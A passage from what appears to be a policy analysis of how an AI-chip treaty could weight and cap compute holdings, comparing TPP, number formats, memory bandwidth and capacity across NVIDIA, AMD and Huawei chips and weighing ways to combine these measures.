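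Scher and colleagues' draft has the same problem because it counts operations in two ways. For chips it uses TPP, which discounts short formats. For training runs it uses either the FP16 equivalent or the actual number of operations in the developer's chosen format, whichever is higher, so a 4-bit operation counts in full. Four B300s stay under the limit of 253,184 TPP. At half their FP4 peak, they would do 10^24 operations in about 13 months, whereas 16 H100s at half their FP8 peak would need two years. A developer who could train in FP4 would reach the draft's prohibited level almost twice as fast while staying within the chip limit.

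### Naming the format

The obvious reply is that a treaty can name the format. Instead of the highest TPP, the parties could count FP16 performance only, and the B300 would then be worth 2.3 or 2.5 H100s, depending on the rating. A treaty that uses H100-equivalents needs such a clause in any case. Scher and colleagues define the unit by FP16 speed "or" by TPP, and their version of the TPP formula omits BIS's instruction to use the highest value. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow four B300s if the 4-bit TPP counts but six or seven if FP16 does. (The draft's memory limit would stop the holder at four either way.)

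Counting only FP16 performance would undercount Rubin, which gained much more speed in FP8 than in FP16. A ceiling of 50,000 H100-equivalents in FP16 would allow about 12,400 Rubins, with the FP8 performance of almost 110,000 H100s. Developers who train in FP8 would have more than twice the computing power the ceiling appears to allow. A chip with no FP16 circuits would count as zero unless the treaty had a special rule for it.

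Naming FP8 would solve the problem with Rubin and give a sensible value for the B300. But the A100 does not support FP8, so the parties would still need a special rule for it. They could avoid both gaps by taking the higher of the 16-bit and 8-bit TPPs and ignoring 4-bit performance. An A100 would then count as 0.3 H100s, a B300 as 2.3 or 2.5, and a Rubin as 8.8.

For a ceiling meant to limit training, this looks like the best of the simple options as long as developers don't train in FP4. If they started to, the ceiling would become too loose. The accuracy NVIDIA claims for its 4-bit format is a reason to expect that they might, and also to count FP4 now if the ceiling is meant to limit running models. BIS's choice of the highest value is cruder, but it prevents a chip from having a low TPP and a high speed in some format the drafters forgot.

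Even if a treaty names the number format, its parties could dispute a chip's rating. Rubin's 4-bit rating for training gives a TPP of 140,000, the same as in FP8. If its higher rating for inference qualified as a dense speed, the TPP would be 200,000 and each Rubin would count as 12.6 H100s instead of 8.8. A holder with 790 million TPP could have about 5,640 Rubins at the lower rating and 3,950 at the higher one. The parties could avoid this dispute by leaving 4-bit performance out of the treaty.

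### Peak speed and actual work

Because TPP uses peak speeds, it overstates the work that chips do. Scher and colleagues, for example, assume that chips run at half their FP8 peak when they estimate what training runs cost. Their draft nevertheless calculates a cluster's "effective" computing capacity from the chips' rated TPP, not from the work the chips do. A TPP ceiling therefore limits the work a holder can do, but the holder will normally do much less than the limit allows.

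Chips deliver different proportions of their peak performance, depending on the chip and the task. A holder with twice the TPP therefore can't necessarily do twice the work, as it could if every chip delivered the same proportion. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but generates text much faster because of its memory. A holder who replaced 50,000 H100s with 50,000 H200s would report the same total but could serve far more users. To correct for this, parties would have to replace ratings with measured performance.

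## The case for counting memory as well

The parties could partly correct this problem by limiting total memory bandwidth as well as TPP. Swapping 50,000 H100s for H200s would raise a holder's total bandwidth by 43%, from 167,500 to 240,000 TB/s. If bandwidth were also capped at 167,500 TB/s, the holder could have only about 34,900 H200s.

### How bandwidth limits text generation

The chip rereads the model's weights for every token (a word or part of a word) that it generates. The weights that the model uses in a given step are known as the active weights, and the time needed to read them puts an upper limit on the chip's speed:

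steps per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per step

Llama 2 70B has 70 billion weights and uses all of them for each token. In an 8-bit format each weight takes up one byte, so a chip serving a single user reads 70 GB per token. An H100 reads 3,350 GB per second, which limits it to 48 tokens per second. An H200 can reach 69, although its arithmetic circuits are no faster.

The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 140 billion operations. An H100 that produces 48 tokens per second does 6.7 trillion operations per second, about 0.3% of its FP8 peak.

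Operators make better use of the chip by batching, or processing several users' requests together. The chip still reads 70 GB per step, but it uses each weight once for every request, so eight requests yield eight tokens. Output grows in proportion to the batch until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. On the H100 this happens at about 295 requests, when both take 21 milliseconds. In larger batches, operations per second limit output.

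The table shows the most tokens per second that each chip could generate with Llama 2 70B across all users. The H20 figure is based on the commonly published bandwidth of 4 TB/s.

| Requests in batch | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 69 | 57 |
| 8 | 383 | 549 | 457 |
| 32 | 1,531 | 2,194 | 1,829 |
| 100 | 4,786 | 6,857 | 2,114 |
| 300 | 14,136 | 14,136 | 2,114 |

Real speeds can be much lower. The table implies that an H200 with 32 requests should be almost six times as fast as an H100 with 8, but in NVIDIA's benchmark with those batch sizes it was only 1.9 times as fast. One likely reason is that the table leaves out the time spent reading the user's input. IFP calls this stage "prefill" and the writing of the answer "decode". In prefill the chip processes many tokens at once, so the bottleneck is usually operations per second, while in decode it is usually bandwidth.

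The table also leaves out the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Each request has its own cache, which the chip must read at every step. Suppose an H200 holds the 70 GB of weights and 71 requests with 1 GB of cache each. Its memory is then full, and reading all of it takes 29 milliseconds. Multiplying by the weights takes only 5 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time even though the chip cannot fit another request.

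An operator could in principle spread the model over more chips to make room for larger batches. But according to IFP, chips work with much smaller batches when they run models than when they train them, because training data is all available from the start, while user requests arrive unpredictably and need a quick answer.

Bandwidth also has the advantage of not depending on the number format. A B300 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100 in any format, but its TPP is 2.3 to 3.8 times the H100's, depending on the format. Hopper chips also get much of the benefit of 4-bit weights when they generate text, because they can store the weights in 4 bits and calculate in FP8, which halves the data they have to read.

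### The H20

NVIDIA's H20 is the best test of whether a ceiling needs to count memory. It equals about 0.15 of an H100 by TPP but about 1.2 by bandwidth. In the table above, the H20 is 19% faster than the H100 in small batches, and the H100 overtakes it only when batches reach about 45 requests.

If a cap allowed the TPP of 50,000 H100s, a holder could instead have about 334,000 H20s, with eight times the total memory bandwidth. The 1.46 million H20s that IFP counted worldwide equal 218,000 H100s in FP8 performance but about 1.7 million H100s in memory bandwidth.

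Customers wanted the H20. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter ending 27 April 2025, or about 400,000 chips at the $11,500 price IFP uses. However, Chinese companies could not legally buy H100s, so the sales do not prove that these companies would have chosen fast memory over fast arithmetic.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA it would need a licence to export H20s to China, and five days later said the requirement would last indefinitely. In a securities filing, NVIDIA (2025) disclosed that the requirement also applied to any chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the speed of a chip's links to other chips and the rest of the system. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308.

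These criteria do not mention TPP, so a chip could need a licence however slow its arithmetic was. But they are too vague for a treaty, because the filing gives no figure in gigabytes per second and does not explain how to combine the two bandwidths. An agency deciding one application at a time can manage without exact numbers, but parties adding up the bandwidth of thousands of chips need them.

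The US government said it restricted H20 sales to China because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* claimed that Tencent had put H20s into a data centre for training a large model, and that this probably broke earlier rules on supercomputers. The episode shows that officials considered memory and chip links important in large clusters, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted to restrict text generation.

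The change led NVIDIA, which had designed the H20 around the old TPP threshold, to take a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. It had expected up to $5.5 billion. If a treaty began with TPP and added memory later, both chip makers and holders could face similar costs.

### The two-part test of January 2026

Nine months later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a numerical threshold for memory bandwidth. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exports to China and Macau for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the type of memory in the stacks beside the processor. BIS previously presumed it would refuse such exports, but it now decides case by case for chips that fall below both thresholds and meet further conditions. It names the H200 and AMD's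 MI325X as examples.

The definition of total DRAM bandwidth would suit a treaty better than the wording of April 2025. It covers memory inside the package, such as the stacks on an H100, and memory outside it, such as the chips on a gaming card's circuit board. If the processor reaches some DRAM over its links to other parts of the system, the exporter must count that bandwidth as either DRAM or interconnect bandwidth, so a maker cannot keep DRAM out of the figures by moving it to another part of the server.

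Exporters must also report each chip's interconnect bandwidth, power consumption and in-package DRAM capacity, but the two-part test doesn't limit any of these. The rule also limits the volume of exports, which it measures by adding up TPP alone. It is therefore a precedent for testing the memory bandwidth of a single chip, but not for adding up memory bandwidth across a whole stock of chips.

So far the bandwidth test makes little difference to the chips in this comparison. The B200, B300 and Rubin fail both tests, and the A100, H20, H100 and H200 pass both. The bandwidth test is meant for chips that makers might design in future, such as an H20 with memory as fast as a B200's.

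The chip tariff mentioned earlier, a 25% duty that took effect on 15 January 2026, uses the same two measures. Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) sets two bands:

| Band | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Second | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

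The White House named the H200, which falls in the first band, and the MI325X as examples of covered chips, according to Pillsbury (2026). The tariff exempts most uses inside the United States. Pillsbury concludes that in practice it seems to apply to chips bound for China, which must enter the US for testing before export.

Each band has a lower and an upper limit because the tariff has to pick out particular products. An H200 with slightly faster memory, say 5,100 GB/s, would escape the tariff and still qualify for case-by-case review. The bands also don't match the export rule exactly, since a chip with a TPP of 21,050 could fall under the tariff but would be too powerful for the relaxed export policy. A ceiling on holdings couldn't work this way, because it has to count every chip and give more weight to better ones.

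### The H200 and the B30A

The ranking of two chips considered for export to China in late 2025 also depends on the measure used. The Trump administration rejected the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip with roughly half the performance of a B300, but soon afterwards approved the H200. If the B30A had exactly half the B300's rating, its TPP would be 27,000 to 30,000, or 1.7 to 1.9 times that of the H200. But *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) reports that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A.

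The B30A would have been a better purchase than the H200 for training. IFP estimated that, to match the FP8 performance of an American developer's B300 cluster, a Chinese developer would pay about 50% more with H200s and only 20% more with B30As. But the H200 offered about as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300. A government that mainly wanted to limit text generation would therefore have had little reason to be stricter about the B30A than about the H200.

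On these estimates, the B30A would pass the bandwidth half of the January test and fail the TPP half, but only because BIS uses the highest TPP across all number formats. Its FP8 performance alone would give a TPP of 18,000 to 20,000, below the limit of 21,000. A treaty that limited both memory and TPP would therefore still need a rule for which number formats count.

The next table compares chips with the H100, which counts as 1 in every column. It uses each chip's highest TPP in any format and takes the H20's memory capacity as 96 GB, the commonly published figure. The B30A row is based on the estimates above.

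| Chip | TPP | Bandwidth | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ascend 910C (est.) | 0.8 | 1.0 | – |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B30A (est.) | 1.7–1.9 | 1.2 | – |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| B300 | 3.4–3.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 6.6 | 3.6 |

### Bandwidth and capacity

A treaty that limits memory has to specify whether the limit applies to capacity or bandwidth, because one can increase without the other. The B300 has 50% more capacity than the B200 but the same bandwidth. Rubin has the same capacity as the B300 but 2.75 times the bandwidth.

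The difference is greatest for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose such a model has 700 billion weights in an 8-bit format and uses 40 billion of them per token. The operator needs at least nine H100s or five H200s to hold the 700 GB of weights, but the chips read only 40 GB per token when serving a single user. Bandwidth limits how fast the model runs once the operator has enough memory capacity to run it.

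SemiAnalysis considers bandwidth far more important for operators who spread a model over several servers. Extra capacity per chip still helps them, but less than it helps operators who use a single server, presumably because many servers together have plenty of memory. This favours capping bandwidth for large holders, though capacity may be more useful for limiting small, isolated groups of chips.

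The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses memory capacity in roughly that way. It requires monitoring for any group of chips that exceeds either the computing performance of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 GB. The memory limit is meant to prevent illegal training runs spread over separate groups of chips.

For most of the chips in the table, the memory limit is the stricter one. The performance limit alone would allow 106 H20s outside monitored facilities, but the memory limit reduces that to 13. It also reduces A100s from 50 to 16 and H200s from 16 to 9. For Rubin, the performance limit is stricter, allowing only one chip, while the memory limit would allow four.

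Scher and colleagues include this limit even though they rank memory below operations per second. Their ranking is therefore an objection only to replacing TPP with memory, not to limiting both.

### Chips that use on-chip memory

A cap on DRAM bandwidth would leave out chips that keep a model's weights in SRAM, a faster kind of memory built into the processor die. SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit than DRAM, so each chip can store only a little. The LP30, for example, has 500 MB of SRAM, while an H100 has 80 GB of DRAM. But a rack of 256 LP30s has 128 GB of SRAM, enough to hold Llama 2 70B in an 8-bit format. If the rack ran the model entirely from SRAM, it would use none of its owner's DRAM bandwidth allowance.

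BIS's two-part test has the same gap. The LP30's FP8 speed gives it a TPP of 9,600, well below 21,000. With its weights in SRAM and no DRAM attached, it would have a DRAM bandwidth of zero. The test includes memory speed largely because of text generation, but a chip designed specifically for fast text generation would fall below both thresholds.

Adding all SRAM to the definition would also count the SRAM in GPUs, which they use for temporary storage while the weights stay in DRAM. An H100's count would then include very fast memory that is too small to hold a large model. The parties could count SRAM only on chips designed to store weights there, but they would have to agree on which chips those are, and operators can change where the weights are stored by changing the software.

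Keeping a TPP limit alongside the bandwidth limit is a simpler safeguard. The rack of LP30s has a total TPP of about 2.5 million, equal to that of 155 H100s and almost ten times Scher and colleagues' performance limit. TPP may still undervalue the rack for text generation, but the rack would not count as zero.

### What a bandwidth ceiling alone would miss

Replacing TPP with bandwidth would leave training largely uncontrolled. A ceiling equal to the bandwidth of 50,000 H100s would allow either 41,875 H20s or about 7,600 Rubins. The H20s would match the FP8 performance of 6,300 H100s, while the Rubins would match that of 67,300, almost eleven times as much. The Rubins would also be much faster at prefill, so the two holdings would be far from equal even for running models.

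Links between chips can matter as much as memory. IFP found that H200s and Blackwells give about the same performance per dollar on many inference workloads. But industry experts told IFP that H200s in their usual groups of eight would give 2.5 to 5 times less performance per dollar than Blackwells on large mixture-of-experts models at typical commercial speeds. NVIDIA links up to 72 Blackwells in one group, and neither TPP nor memory bandwidth accounts for these links.

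Bandwidth ratings can also be as misleading as performance ratings. According to IFP, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 96% of the H100's bandwidth and 76% of its FP8 performance. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performs only 60% as well as the H100, and also describes Huawei's chips as less reliable. Both ratings overstate the chip's actual performance, bandwidth by more. A second limit based on bandwidth would therefore make China use up its allowance faster than its chips' actual performance justified.

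Developers can also change how much memory their models need. IFP describes a technique from DeepSeek, multi-head latent attention, that reduces memory use, which lets chips use more of their arithmetic speed. DeepSeek later switched to a variant that reduces both memory use and the number of operations. If developers find ways to read less data per token, the same chips will be able to generate more text than the drafters of a bandwidth ceiling intended.

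## How to add up chips of different generations

A ceiling on TPP, bandwidth or both needs a way to turn a mixed stock into a total. The usual method starts with a reference chip. Every other chip gets a weight, which is its specification divided by the reference chip's. The parties multiply each weight by the number of chips held and add up the results:

total = sum over all models of (number held × model's specification ÷ reference chip's specification)

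If the reference is the H100 and the specification is TPP, an A100 has a weight of 4,992 ÷ 15,824, or 0.32. A holder with 10,000 A100s and 10,000 H100s therefore has about 13,200 H100-equivalents.

Analysts already use this method for whole companies. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026: 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, 320,000 Ascend 950DTs and 430,000 of the older Ascend 910Cs. Each 950 has about 0.5 times the TPP of an H100 and each 910C about 0.8 times, so the total is roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put NVIDIA's output at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. By these estimates, NVIDIA would make about 4 times as many chips as Huawei, with about 26 times the total TPP.

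The Huawei chips also show why a treaty shouldn't simply give newer chips higher weights. Both versions of the 950 are newer than the 910C but slower. The two versions share a compute die, so they have the same TPP, but the 950PR has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the 950DT has 4 TB/s. Measured by bandwidth, the 950PR counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents and the 950DT as 1.2.

McGuire considers performance multiplied by quantity the best single metric for a country's output of AI hardware. Epoch AI is more cautious and calls H100-equivalents an on-paper comparison that leaves out memory, software and the links between chips. These omissions hardly matter when one company's output is 26 times another's, but they matter more for a cap, where a difference of a few percent can decide whether a holder complies.

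Even Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents in more than one way. It used TPP for the comparison with Huawei, but its database of chip sales uses peak 8-bit operations (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Based on NVIDIA's server-page ratings, a million B300s would be 3.4 million H100-equivalents by TPP and 2.3 million by 8-bit operations.

### Three holders

Suppose holder A has 100,000 H20s, holder B has 30,000 H100s and holder C has 10,000 B300s. The table shows their totals in H100-equivalents, using the higher of NVIDIA's two ratings for the B300.

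| Measure | A: 100,000 H20s | B: 30,000 H100s | C: 10,000 B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Highest TPP | 15,000 | 30,000 | 38,000 |
| FP16 performance | 15,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 119,000 | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| Memory capacity | 120,000 | 30,000 | 36,000 |

Ranking by TPP moves A from first place to last, because each H20 has a weight of only 0.15, and C from last to first, because each B300 has a weight of 3.8. But a third of a B300's TPP comes from its extra FP4 speed, so counting only FP16 performance cuts C's total to 25,000 and puts B first.

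A again has the most memory bandwidth because an H20 has faster memory than an H100. A B300's memory is twice as fast as an H20's, but C has only a tenth as many chips as A. C overtakes B in memory capacity, since a B300 has 3.6 times the H100's capacity but only 2.4 times its bandwidth.

B's total never changes because its chips are the reference. A's total varies by a factor of eight, so A and C would probably disagree about which unit to use before they discussed how large the limit should be.

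The same choice affects current arguments about exports. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for American customers, because both models use the same kind of memory stack. IFP concludes that the US would lose 1.7 times as much processing performance as China gained. Measured by memory bandwidth, the US would lose only 1.25 times as much as China gained.

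### Four ways to combine measures

A treaty can use one measure, though this leaves out whatever that measure doesn't capture. It can set a separate ceiling for each measure and require holders to stay under all of them. It can score each chip on two measures and count only the higher score. Or it can use a weighted average of the measures.

The next table applies these rules to the three holders, with TPP and bandwidth as the two measures and a limit of 40,000 H100-equivalents.

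| Rule | A | B | C | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP only | 15,000 | 30,000 | 38,000 | nobody |
| Bandwidth only | 119,000 | 30,000 | 24,000 | A |
| Separate ceilings (TPP / bandwidth) | 15,000 / 119,000 | 30,000 / 30,000 | 38,000 / 24,000 | A |
| Higher score for each chip | 119,000 | 30,000 | 38,000 | A |
| Index, 50% TPP and 50% bandwidth | 67,000 | 30,000 | 31,000 | A |
| Index, 80% TPP and 20% bandwidth | 36,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | nobody |

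Under separate ceilings, A could keep only 33,500 of its H20s, which would use up its bandwidth allowance but only an eighth of its TPP allowance. A holder can fill both allowances only if its stock as a whole has the same ratio of TPP to bandwidth as an H100. The parties could set the two limits at different levels, say 40,000 by TPP and 80,000 by bandwidth, if they were less concerned about text generation than about training.

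Counting each chip's higher score gives every chip model a single weight, which an inspector can multiply by the number of chips without keeping two totals. A maker also gains nothing from cutting one specification while leaving the other high.

But this rule overstates a stock that mixes different kinds of chip. Suppose a fourth holder has 5,000 B300s and 20,000 H20s. Its stock equals 22,000 H100s by TPP and 36,000 by bandwidth, so it would comply with separate ceilings of 40,000. But under this rule, the B300s count by TPP and the H20s by bandwidth, for a total of 43,000, which is over the limit.

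That would discourage the sensible practice of using different chips for different parts of running a model. According to Epoch AI, Huawei designed the 950PR for reading users' input, which needs fast arithmetic, and the 950DT for work that needs fast memory. An operator that buys both would have the best feature of each counted against its cap.

Under a weighted index, a holder short of bandwidth can use more TPP instead. The percentages are hard to choose. A ranks narrowly first if TPP gets 80% of the weight, but last at 86%. Negotiators cannot work out the right percentages from the chips' specifications, and each party could calculate in advance which ones suited its own stock.

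The choice of reference chip can also change the ranking in an index. With equal weights and the H100 as reference, C's total is 3% higher than B's. With the B300 as reference, B moves ahead of C, and the totals are 27,000 for A, 10,200 for B and 10,000 for C. This happens because the B300 exceeds the H100 by more in TPP than in bandwidth, so dividing by its specifications makes TPP count for less. The rule that takes the higher score has the same problem. A ceiling on one measure and separate ceilings on several both avoid it, because changing the reference only rescales each total.

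Drafters could avoid the problem by fixing the number of index points per unit of TPP and per terabyte per second. They could also multiply the scores and take the square root instead of averaging them, which makes the ranking independent of the reference chip. With this second method, however, chips that keep the model in SRAM and have no DRAM would score zero, however fast their arithmetic.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, measures only how well chips run models. It covers memory and the links between chips as well as operations per second. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks using tools, grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while 8-bit computing performance grew 2.6 times. If a cap on 8-bit performance rose on a schedule, a stock of chips could therefore stay within it while its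 capacity to run AI agents grew much faster.

For a treaty, separate ceilings seem the best of the four. Inspectors have to keep two totals, but both come from the same list of chips. The parties also don't have to agree on how much bandwidth is worth a given amount of TPP.

### When weights change

As chips improve, a weighted index increasingly reflects whichever measure grows fastest. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing performance had doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, a chip ten years newer than the H100 would have 20 times its computing performance and 5.4 times its bandwidth. In an index that weights the two equally, computing performance would contribute almost four-fifths of the new chip's score.

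But drafters can't rely on those rates, because FP8 performance and bandwidth both improved much faster from the H100 to Rubin, four years later. Bandwidth grew less than FP8 performance but more than FP16 performance, so whether an index drifts towards computing or memory depends partly on the number format it uses.

Updating the weights creates a different problem, because it can raise a holder's total without any new chips. Suppose the ceiling is 36,000 H100-equivalents, measured by TPP, and the treaty uses the lower of NVIDIA's two ratings for the B300. C has about 34,000 and complies. If the parties switch to the higher rating, C's total becomes 38,000 and it must give up more than 500 chips.

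The parties could prevent this by fixing each model's weight when they first list it and using new methods only for new models. C could then rely on its total when planning purchases. But if the parties listed the B300 by its 8-bit performance and FP4 later became important, the B300's weight would stay too low, and holders without B300s would have reason to object. Fixed weights therefore work better when the error is a few percent than when developers change how they use the chips.

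### Rated and measured performance

All these weights come from makers' specifications. The alternative is to run the same work on each chip and compare the results. SemiAnalysis publishes such tests in its InferenceX benchmark. One test compares AMD's MI355X with the H100 on the language model Llama 3.3 70B, using FP8 and long inputs, at three response speeds.

| MI355X compared with H100 | Ratio |
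|---|---|
| FP8 performance, rated | 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, rated | 2.4 |
| Output per chip, slowest responses | 2.3 |
| Output per chip, medium responses | 2.3 |
| Output per chip, fastest responses | 1.5 |

The rated figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. Both ratings are close to the measured ratio at the two slower speeds but much too high at the fastest. A treaty based on this one test could weight the MI355X at 1.5 or 2.3, depending on how quickly the parties think an AI system should answer.

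A standard correction wouldn't solve this, because ratings can also be too low. In NVIDIA's benchmark, the H200 outperformed the H100 by more than either its TPP or its bandwidth would suggest, though larger batches may explain part of the difference.

Measured results also change as engineers improve the software. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 model from the day of its release in 2026 and reported significant improvements over the following weeks. A treaty weight based on the first day's results would soon have been out of date.

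The test can be designed to give different systems identical work. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a benchmark that does this by replaying recorded sessions of AI coding agents in a fixed way. This makes the results comparable, but the parties would still have to agree that coding sessions represent the use they want to limit.

### The Ascend 910C

The case for weighting chips by measured performance often relies on the example of Huawei's Ascend 910C. You et al. give its FP16 rating as 780 to 800 teraFLOP/s, or about 80% of the H100's. By that rating, 100,000 of them would count as about 80,000 H100-equivalents, but they would count as 60,000 by the measurement that McGuire credits to DeepSeek's researchers.

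The 60% figure has a weak basis. It seems to go back to an early 2025 post on X by Yuchen Jin, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*. Jin attributed the figure to developers' experience with inference and added that hand-written code would make the chip faster. The quotation omits the model, number format and batch size, so nobody could repeat the test from it.

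Tom's Hardware's later article *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* credited the figure to DeepSeek's researchers and said Jin worked there. But Hyperbolic (2024), which provides computing power for AI, had introduced him the previous year as its co-founder and chief technology officer. Qi, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, took the claim about DeepSeek from an article on the WeChat account AGIHunt. DeepSeek's engineers may have been among the developers Jin had in mind, but crediting the company with the figure looks like a mistake.

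McGuire then uses the figure to argue that the H200 is much better for training than any chip available in China, although Jin was writing about inference. He later says the H100 is "60 percent better" than the 910C, but if the 910C does 60% as much work as the H100, the H100 is 67% better. In 2026 Tom's Hardware was still describing the figure as the result of DeepSeek testing.

In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly equated 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwells, or about four to one. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* calculates that 16,000 Huawei 910Cs would equal 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwells on their 16-bit ratings, so Liang's figure would value the 910Cs 20% to 27% below their ratings. The ratings of Huawei's 950 series imply 4.5 to 5.1 chips per Blackwell. Liang mentioned the 950s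 by name, and if he meant those, he valued them slightly above their ratings.

Even so, the 910C probably falls short of its rating by more than the H100 does. Epoch AI expects this too, because Huawei's software is much less mature than NVIDIA's. But the available evidence does not support a weight of exactly 0.6, and it provides very little information about training.

Even weighting chips by their rated performance requires some decisions. Because they found no published 8-bit rating for the 910C, You and colleagues assumed that it was about twice the FP16 rating. According to Tech Buzz China, the chip does not support FP8 directly, so DeepSeek converts its models to INT8, which uses 8-bit whole numbers. A treaty that counted only FP8 would give the 910C a weight of zero. Its predecessor, the 910B, has several versions with FP16 ratings from 280 to 400 teraFLOP/s. Unless inspectors recorded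 the version, a stock of 400,000 910Bs could count as anything from 113,000 to 162,000 H100-equivalents.

### Chips and the systems around them

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, while NVIDIA's NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack. The table gives each system's total rated performance in H100-equivalents, based on 800 teraFLOP/s in FP16 for each 910C.

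| System | Chips | FP16 | Highest TPP | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 311 | 311 | 367 |
| NVL72 with B300s | 72 | 182 | 273 | 172 |
| NVL72 with Rubins | 72 | 291 | 637 | 473 |

The CloudMatrix is ahead of the B300 rack on every measure and slightly ahead of the Rubin rack in FP16, but by highest TPP the Rubin rack has twice the CloudMatrix's performance. Applying the 60% figure would reduce the CloudMatrix to 230 H100-equivalents, but it would be unfair to compare that with an NVIDIA rack's rated performance, since NVIDIA's chips don't reach their rated performance either.

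According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow claim that the CloudMatrix outperforms systems with H100s or H800s when running DeepSeek's R1 model. Huawei has an interest in that result. Still, the claim and the 60% figure could both be accurate, because a large model's performance depends heavily on the links between chips. The same 910C could count as less than one H100 in a small server and more than one in a CloudMatrix.

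Measured weights would therefore have to apply to whole systems. A holder could then change its total by moving chips from one kind of server to another, and inspectors would have to check the cabling as well as the chips. Rated weights don't reflect differences between systems, but a chip keeps the same weight wherever the holder puts it.

Rated weights also account for performance a chip could gain later. Suppose the parties give the 910C a weight of 0.6 because of its poor software, and Huawei's engineers then bring it up to its rating of 0.8. Everyone who has 910Cs gets a third more computing power from them within the same ceiling. A rated weight would count that performance from the start, which is a real disadvantage for holders, and China in particular, until the software improves. But a ceiling meant to prevent a sudden increase in computing power should use the rating, and China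 could ask for a somewhat higher limit in return.

### Broken, stored and old chips

The simplest option for broken chips is the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft, which counts them until inspectors certify their destruction. A chip that doesn't respond might be beyond repair, or its owner might only have disconnected it. If 2% of C's B300s failed, they would take up about 760 H100-equivalents of its allowance until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. C would therefore have reason to report failures quickly, and inspectors would need to respond quickly.

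Stored chips should also count in full, since their owner can install them. IFP estimated in March 2026 that NVIDIA had about 950,000 unsold H200s, assuming that it had sold none of the stock reported in late 2025 or of the 250,000 it had made since. Those chips would have as much memory bandwidth as 1.36 million H100s. A maker's unsold stock could fill its home country's whole allowance, so a treaty might keep it under seal, count it in a separate category, and add the chips to the buyer's total on delivery.

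It is better to count chips from delivery than from first use. You et al. warn that AMD's sales figures include chips that customers have not yet put into operation. A rule that counted only chips in operation would let a holder build up a reserve of idle ones.

Very old chips need no discount for age. NVIDIA executives said in February 2026 that much of cloud providers' capacity on Ampere chips, the six-year-old generation that includes the A100, was sold out. According to IFP, Google executives said that even the company's eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. An A100 already has a low weight of 0.3 by TPP or 0.6 by bandwidth. Reducing that weight each year would free up allowance for new chips while the old ones did as much work as before.

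### Evidence that would help to choose the weights

The parties have to judge for themselves whether training matters more than running models, because no test can settle that. They could then measure which rating best predicts how well chips do the relevant work. The most useful tests would compare chips whose relative standing changes a lot from one rating to another. The H20 and the H100 are a good pair, because the H20 is far behind in TPP but ahead in bandwidth. Comparing the MI355X with the H100 would be less useful, since the MI355X's advantage is almost the same in FP8 performance and bandwidth.

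An independent laboratory could train the same model on the H20 and the H100, then run several models on each chip at different batch sizes and response speeds. If the H20 did about 0.15 times as much training work as the H100 but generated about 1.2 times as much text in typical commercial use, the parties would have good evidence for setting separate ceilings on TPP and bandwidth. If it generated much less text than that, a separate bandwidth ceiling would matter less. The laboratory would have to publish its software and let each party's engineers improve it, so that nobody could blame a low result on poor programming.

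Prices provide some evidence without any tests. Epoch AI puts a B300 at roughly $40,000, about 3.5 times the $11,500 that IFP uses for an H20. The B300 has 25 times the H20's TPP but only twice its bandwidth, so buyers apparently value the H20 far more than they would if they valued chips in proportion to TPP. But export restrictions distort the H20's price as well as its sales figures. Prices from a market without such restrictions would be more informative, but few companies there would have a reason to buy an H20.

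## Whether a fixed ceiling tightens or loosens as chips improve

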